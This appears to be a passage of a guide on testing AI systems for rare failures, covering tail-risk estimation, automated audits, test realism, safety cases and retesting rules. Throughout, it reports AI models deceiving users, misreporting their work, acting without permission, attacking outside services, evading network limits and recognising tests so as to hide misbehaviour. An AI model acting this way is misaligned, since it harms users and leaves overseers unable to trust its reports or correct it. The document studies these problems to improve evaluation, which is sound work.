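The estimated failure rate is 0.02%, or one task in 5,000. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would have an 82% chance of showing no failures.

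The estimate is sensitive to the zero in the second row, where one failure would have multiplied it by eleven. Because 500 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, the upper bound for all tasks is also about 0.6%, twice what 1,000 clean random tasks would have given. Oversampling gives a much better measurement of a failure that the tester already suspects, but weaker protection against one that nobody suspects.

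*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, and warns that the estimate can become unstable or collapse even though the test produces more failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a search over inputs for the rarest events often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. A tester should report such a zero as "not found".

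Software can sometimes learn from early test results where a model is likely to fail, instead of testers having to guess. Kim and colleagues tried this on school maths problems in which names and numbers could vary. In one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. Asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. Concentrating on such inputs cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though the reduction was much smaller in other cases. To limit the effect of any failures the software overlooked, Kim and colleagues kept some of the original random cases. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, so the method is untested where failures are rarest, and nobody knows whether safety failures cluster as tightly as arithmetic mistakes.

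Rare failures also come from the randomness of a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

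Since few testers can afford 10,000 answers per question, Angell and colleagues steered each model towards unsafe answers and gave every harmful answer the weight

p(answer | original model) / p(answer | steered model)

If the steered model is 50 times as likely as the original to write a certain failing answer, that answer counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. Like other steering, it requires access to the model's internal activity. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request, and innocent rewording shifted the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the steered model by sampling more from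 half-written answers that look likely to end in a failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for severe behaviour in stages. At each stage it keeps, for example, the worst tenth of the answers and looks for new prompts near the ones that produced them. If three stages each keep a tenth, and 20 of the last 100 answers reach the tester's threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method found extremely long, expensive answers in every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. But it builds its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how common the behaviour is in use.

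### Extrapolating from the worst queries

All of these methods need the test to produce some failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures from small tests that had produced none. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour on a given attempt. A model may refuse all 1,000 queries in a test when asked each one once, yet have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying with the query that has the highest elicitation probability. From such a test, they try to predict the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

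Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume, with some support from the statistics of extreme values, that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −log Q by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for the worst in 100,000. Nobody has seen a failure, but the forecast is that a determined user would soon get one.

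To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

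Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation. Angell and colleagues criticise such stand-ins as hand-crafted. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring what a developer wants to know. It sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also forecast how system prompts would affect answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and similar behaviour. The average error was five percentage points, although a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

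The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, and Jones and colleagues warn that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. They have checked it only up to a thousandfold increase. Extrapolating a trend also can't predict a failure with a different cause from those in the sample. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt looks like a code template, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment, and no test query looks like one, the problem won't show up in the worst ten queries.

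### How an automated audit works

Estimating a probability requires somebody to have defined the failure first. To look for failures that nobody has defined, testers can have one AI model invent situations for another. In Petri, the audit that appeared earlier as a check on repairs, a run goes as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a description in ordinary language of a situation to explore. In one example, an investment adviser's AI model finds a file saying that from tomorrow it must favour high-risk products for every client.
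2. An auditor model builds the scene and plays the users and the tools. If the tested model refuses or the conversation stalls, the auditor can rewind and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial of 111 seed instructions on 14 models, which found models that deceived users, undermined oversight and helped with harmful requests. Models that discovered wrongdoing in a fictional company sometimes reported it to outsiders, more often when they were acting autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved. But some also did so when the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents explicitly described as safe. The models seem to have responded partly to the story's resemblance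 to a case of wrongdoing, which is a reason to retest any striking result with the wrongdoing removed.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a later round with 181 seeds, in which xAI's Grok 4 took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that it no longer belongs to a company whose models it tests.

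The audit can reveal unexpected behavior, but people still have to think of most of the situations it tests. In 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on a human idea. The audit will probably miss a failure that depends on circumstances no seed writer has imagined.

### Realism, and why the counts are not rates

Audits invented from scratch are easy to recognise. Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users did. Rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor reduced the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47%. Some models then missed the temptation because the auditor had buried it among routine material. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such changes may therefore mean only that the model never noticed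 the opportunity.

A model's remarks are a poor measure of whether it recognizes a test, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model one audit and one real session and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit half the time. It picked ordinary audits for reward hacking 4.6% of the time, and audits that borrowed real system prompts, tools and code 32.8% of the time. The tested model cheated about as often in both kinds of audit. For a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never picked the audit, even when it used the same resources. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

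In that case, the situation itself revealed that it was a test, and this problem may have no complete solution. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Extreme situations are rare in real life, so a model has some reason to classify them as tests even when they are real.

Improving one part of an audit may not improve the whole. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to tell from real ones but did not make long audits more convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that judges preferred audits run inside real coding software to ordinary Petri audits 59% of the time on harmless tasks. However, the audits in coding software did slightly worse than the ordinary ones when compared with real sessions (13.6% against 15.8%).

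Even a perfectly realistic audit would not give the rate of failure in use, because the people who write the seeds decide how often each opportunity to misbehave arises. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 10 of 100 audits. If the tester adds 100 seeds that offer no opportunity for blackmail, the rate halves to 5% with no change in the model. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores to compare models. The auditor can also rewind and keep trying until the model misbehaves, which pushes the count up. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often and how severely one chosen behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios. This gives a steadier figure for that behaviour, but it is still a rate across invented scenarios.

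The judges add some noise. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between the two scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 was also more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models. A tester should use judges from more than one company and read a sample of the transcripts that scored well, since any failures the judges missed would be among them.

### Attackers who adapt

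Guardrails that pass a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will stop someone who can see each refusal and change the next attempt. The test needs such an attacker, either a specialist or a capable model, who knows how the guardrail works and has a stated limit on time and attempts.

The result of such a test is an amount of effort. Others can check and extend a result like "Two specialists found no way through in 40 hours." "The filter blocked 99.9% of attacks" is much less informative, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining 0.1% and can use it repeatedly. The rule of three doesn't apply, since an adaptive attacker's attempts are neither independent nor random draws from a fixed population.

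### Models that no test of behaviour can separate

Some pairs of safe and unsafe models would give the same answers in a test. A model that is only a look-up table of answers to a test of dangerous knowledge would appear highly capable, but it couldn't answer any other question. Another model might check whether each input comes from the test, return a harmless component's answer if it does, and use its dangerous abilities freely if it doesn't. Its test results would be identical to those of the harmless component alone. These examples are unrealistic, but they show that drawing a wider conclusion from test results requires an assumption about what kind of model produced them.

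The look-up table is the lesser worry because it will have no entries for questions the tester writes after the developer has finalised the model. If the second model can recognise a test by its style, new questions won't expose it, but cases drawn from real use might because they wouldn't have that style. Even these cases can miss rare failures. A model that becomes dangerous in response to a cue that appears once in 10 million conversations would probably pass a million perfectly realistic ones.

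The usual reply is to examine the model's internals. The second model must internally distinguish tests from real use, and a probe might detect this even if the model's answers never reveal it. But a probe, like a filter, learns from examples and may not work on new ones. Heidari and colleagues could pick the layer where their probe worked best because they knew which prompts were tests, but nobody has equivalent labels for a disposition that a model may be hiding.

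Researchers can test an audit on a model they have trained to misbehave, because they know what the audit should find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. This is a useful check, but a model that acquired a bad disposition by accident and concealed it might look quite different, both in its behaviour and in its internal activity. Probes are also limited because they read a model's activity while it processes an input. If a test never includes the cue for a dormant behaviour, a probe can't detect the activity that the cue triggers. Finding the behaviour without the cue would mean reading it from the model's parameters, which nobody can yet do reliably.

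Inspection is still worth doing because it depends on different assumptions from a behavioural test, so a model that could fool one might not fool both.

### Searching for rare failures in the coding agent

Suppose the company can afford 10,000 runs of build 4.2. It could divide them as follows:

| Runs | Purpose | If they find no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tasks drawn at random from the logs | Bound the overall rate | The rate on such tasks is probably below 0.05% |
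| 3,000 shared-folder tasks | Measure a suspected risk | The rate on those tasks is probably below 0.1% |
| 900 automated audits | Find new kinds of failure | These seeds and this auditor found nothing |
| 100 attempts by a specialist who adapts | Test the permission rules | The rules held for that long against that person |

A tester can turn an audit finding into a rough failure rate by looking up how often the situation occurs in real use. Suppose that in audits where the agent's password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file, the agent uses the colleague's password 30% of the time. The tester searches the logs and finds that the same situation arises in one task in 20,000. That gives 1.5 failures per 100,000 tasks, or about 30 a year if the agent does 2 million tasks a year. The 30% figure may not hold in real work, so the tester should also rerun the situation in restored copies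 of the sessions where it arose. Logs of 2 million tasks would contain about 100 such sessions, enough to tell a 30% rate from a 3% one.

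## Decide how far to rely on a result and when it expires

Whether a company should use a system depends on its failure rate, how often it will run, and how much harm each failure does. The claim sheet for the coding agent puts violations below 1.5% of tasks, which would allow up to 30,000 violations at 2 million tasks a year. If an engineer needs ten minutes to restore a file from backup, the repairs would take up to 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three people. The company might accept that if the agent saves much more time than the repairs take. The same violations would do almost no harm in a throwaway copy of a repository, but even one could be unacceptable in a folder that holds the only copy of customers' records. The company should therefore decide separately for each kind of access whether the result is good enough.

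### What a result leads to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, ties requirements to measured capability levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical" while still in development, OpenAI also requires safeguards at that stage, "irrespective of deployment plans". A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top management can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

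Test results also affect training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August 2026, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to gather more evidence of alignment. This order is sensible, but small runs may not reveal behaviour that appears only above a certain level of capability. When OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that month, it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which kept the pause from delaying the research needed to end it.

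OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review between stages. During training, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more. The later decisions are harder to support because they depend more on tests of what a model tends to do, which are easier to game than tests of whether a sandbox holds.

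A bad test result doesn't necessarily make a developer pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it didn't have adequate protections ready before a model reached the next level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders can no longer predict the decision from the test result.

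### What a safety case adds

A safety case includes the reasoning that a list of passed tests leaves to the reader. AISI's definition, which Anthropic adopted in 2024 for some safety case sketches, ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic thinks a full safety case for an AI system could run to hundreds of pages. It would ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it probably couldn't give a mathematical guarantee. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment.

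Suppose the company wants to let build 4.2 of its coding agent work in live repositories and will accept at most ten permanently lost files a year. A very short safety case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to change files outside its folder in 0.5% of tasks | Replays of recent sessions | Further training, new tools or a new mix of tasks |
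| The permission rules miss 1% of those attempts | Attempts from the logs, run against the rules | An edit to the rules, or an agent better at getting round them |
| Backups fail to restore 1% of damaged files | Monthly restoration drills | A change of backup system, or agent access to the backups |
| These failures are unrelated | Tests of the rules on the tasks where the agent strays most | Any cause that defeats two protections at once |

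If the last claim is true, the company can multiply the rates to get one lost file in 2 million tasks, or about one a year. But suppose most attempts involve a shared folder that the rules cover badly, and the rules miss half of the attempts. The company would then lose about 50 files a year, five times its limit, even though the agent strays no more often and the backups work just as well. A list of passed tests would not include the claim that the failures are unrelated, so nobody would be asked to check it.

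OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

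Several of OpenAI's guidelines address problems that weaken test results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which development can't proceed. The guidelines also say that developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding or penalising it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI also recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so the attacker is about as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain.

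The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for internal use and for release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the organisational steps, including written dissents before a run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be a vast improvement on current practice. But he doubts anyone can list all the risks, and would not regard the result as an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count attempts as misalignment incidents even if a safeguard blocks them or the model gives up for tactical reasons. This would be an improvement, for the same reason that a tester should count escape attempts.

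A safety case is also harder to enforce than a pass mark. In 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict. This is a good reason, but someone has to judge the argument, and Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. The people who judge it usually work for Anthropic, because the company's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two situations. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information that outsiders would need. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

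### Rules for repeating the tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan to evaluate models before deployment, during training and after deployment. Their policies differ on which changes require a new evaluation.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The company must publish a risk report "every 3-6 months", covering its public models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than before. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, the analysis is due "within 30 days of determining" that the risk from misalignment or automated research has increased significantly.

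The rule for public models rightly compares a new model with those already analysed. If Anthropic compared it with the previous release, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering an analysis. But the rule depends on capability, so a public model that became more deceptive after further training, without becoming more capable, could wait for the next regular report. The internal rule covers that case in principle, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that the risk has grown, and by then the model may have been in use for some time. Anthropic also publishes system cards with its releases, so it may test more often than these rules require.

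An older version of the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it once finished its tests three days late, and that the extra time produced better elicitation. It lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Testing more often is not necessarily safer if each test is rushed and makes the model look weaker than it is. But six months is a long time when OpenAI could have a candidate to replace GPT-6 Astra within a month of its release.

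The levels in the *Preparedness Framework* determine what happens after a measurement. The rule against deployment applies to "models that reach a High capability threshold", so a model that behaves worse without reaching that threshold does not trigger it. The safety reviews between stages partly cover this case because they also consider alignment.

European rules add other triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the EU AI Act and a California law. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to some internal models that might circumvent oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. This is a weaker duty than repeating the tests. OpenAI must also revise a report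 if later training changes the model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

The table compares what would trigger a new assessment before the next regular one. OpenAI's levels are included because reaching one triggers new safeguards.

| Rule | More capable model | Worse behaviour after training | New tools | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Yes, if the gain is significant | No | Only through greater capability | No |
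| Anthropic, internal models | Yes, if the risk rises significantly | Yes, if the risk rises significantly | Only if they raise that risk | Only if they raise that risk |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Yes, on reaching a level | No | Only through greater capability | No |
| EU rules, as Blockport describes them | Yes, after further training | Not unless capabilities change | Yes, if the risk rises | No |

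A released model is least protected when a new group of people starts using it. If a company gives schoolchildren access to an assistant built for engineers, the model and its tools stay the same, but most of the old test cases become irrelevant. A regular review might catch this only months later. An incident should also trigger a review. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance for developers from three US agencies, which includes confirming that AI agents are contained before they resume work.

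### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

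Neither fault is a dangerous capability, so a developer that tested only for capabilities could have released the model. OpenAI also had an older model to compare it with. If a test is somewhat unrealistic, both models' scores may be wrong by a similar amount, and the difference between them can still be informative. That would not hold if the newer model recognised the tests much more or less often than the older one.

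The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if safety and profit conflicted. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an agent that misreports its work. A model that pleased customers but behaved dangerously in rare cases would be a harder test of the company's process.

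OpenAI said in September that it hoped to build later GPT-6 models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. On 18 November, it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". By 1 December, AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the simulated company network described earlier. That test measured hacking ability, so it doesn't show whether the later model is more honest or more careful about permission.

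Trying again from the same base model is reasonable, but repeated attempts can select for passing the tests without fixing the faults. Suppose a model that still has the faults would pass by luck 20% of the time. If a developer trains five such models and releases the first to pass, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the final candidate and replacing them if it fails.

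### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI responds to the evaluation gap described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in limited steps, watching it closely and using what goes wrong to improve the next step. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so monitored use has to reveal the rest. Its main example is its long-running model, whose failures in limited internal use led to new tests and a new monitor.

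Mowshowitz objects that patching each failure as it appears leads to a worse one later. A simple mechanism could produce this. Suppose a model has 200 faults, and each round of monitoring reveals 90% of the half that are easy to detect and 10% of the half that are hard to detect. The developer finds and repairs 100 faults in the first round, then finds only 18 of the remaining 100 in the second. The number found has fallen by 82%, but the number present at the start of each round has fallen by only half, and 90 of the 100 faults left after the first round are hard to detect.

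The model is still safer than it was, so the objection holds only if there is some further problem. The hidden faults may be more serious than the repaired ones, or the repairs might teach the model to conceal its behaviour. The developer could also respond to the falling count of detected failures by giving the model more access, so that a remaining fault does more damage. This last problem is the easiest to prevent, because the developer can keep access fixed until it has measured how many failures the monitor misses, for instance by planting known ones.

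Events so far partly support both sides. OpenAI's repairs to the long-running model did well in a replay. But its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Mowshowitz expects such incidents to continue. These incidents show that repairs have not ended the problem, but not that failures are getting steadily worse, since querying a chatbot is much less serious than attacking another company. OpenAI also went beyond patching single failures. It now thinks frontier training should run without any live internet access, which would block many routes at once.

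Better evidence would come from comparing successive releases that have the same access and are watched by a monitor with a known miss rate. The results would support OpenAI's view if new kinds of failure became rarer and milder, and tests built from old incidents caught more of them before release. They would support Mowshowitz's view if incidents became more severe or more of them involved concealment.

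The argument for learning from use is strong where failures are small, visible and reversible. Suppose the coding agent damages one file in every 3,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks would probably reveal the problem, with about three files damaged. If each failure instead published a customer's private data, three would be too many, and fixing the agent would not undo them. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about the damage that training can cause. He would accept some expected damage if it is well within OpenAI's means and OpenAI pays for it, but that reasoning no longer applies if the damage is potentially unlimited.

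How far to rely on monitoring also depends on how quickly it can stop harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. That may be soon enough to stop a long attack, but not an agent that publishes a password in one step. Help with a biological weapon, a stolen copy of a model and an attack on a power grid would also be too harmful for a developer to wait for one to happen and learn from it. Nor can a developer count on learning from sabotage of AI safety research, which Anthropic points out would generally be irreversible only if nobody had noticed it. For all of these, a developer needs evidence before release that the model can't do the harm or that other safeguards would stop it. Without either, the developer should withhold the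 access that makes the harm possible.

### When the coding agent's results expire

The company should decide in advance what each change will mean, because people will be keen to use a new version once it is ready. In the table, the agent keeps whatever access the remaining valid results support.

| Change | Results it voids | Tests to rerun | Access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model | All results for the agent, and tests of the sandbox and permission rules | The full set, with longer runs and new escape attempts | Isolated copies; the old build does the live work |
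| Further training or a repair | Failure rates and comparisons of test and live behaviour | The judgement set, cases with and without likely cues, and replays | Isolated copies; the old build does the live work |
| Edited system prompt or sampling settings | Failure rates | A random sample of logged tasks, including harmless ones | Live work, with a person approving each file change |
| New tool or network access | Results for tasks that could use it, and sandbox tests | Hand-written cases for the tool, and attacks by a specialist | The old tools only; the new one in simulation |
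| New users, or outsiders' text in the input | Failure rates and filter scores for the new material | Tasks from the new users, and hidden instructions | Unchanged for engineers; suggestions only for others |
| Longer runs or automatic retries | Failure rates per task, and sandbox tests | Requests late in long sessions, counting every attempt to leave the folder | The old limits |
| Different mix of tasks | The overall failure rate | Any new kind of task; reweight the old results for the rest | Unchanged for kinds already tested |
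| Signs that the agent recognises tests or cheats the scorer | Passes that relied on its good behaviour or on that scorer | Test-like and live-like versions of each task, and an audit of passes | A person approves each file change |
| Serious incident | The claims that it contradicts | The incident and variations on it | None for that kind of task until the company confirms containment |
| End of December | The claim as a whole | A fresh random sample of tasks | Unchanged for two weeks, then isolated copies |

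Some results remain valid after the system changes. If the company edits the system prompt, the specialist's failure to get past the permission rules still counts, because the specialist attacked the rules directly. That result expires when the company switches to a more capable model. The restoration drills remain valid after either change, as long as the agent can't reach the backups.

Small edits can add up to a large untested change. An engineer who edits one line of the system prompt each week may reasonably think that no single edit needs a new test, but after three months the prompt could have little in common with the one the tester used. The company should therefore compare each version with the last one it tested, and keep the tested version ready to run. If the new version fails, the engineers can go back to the old one the same day, which makes it easier for the tester to report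 a bad result.
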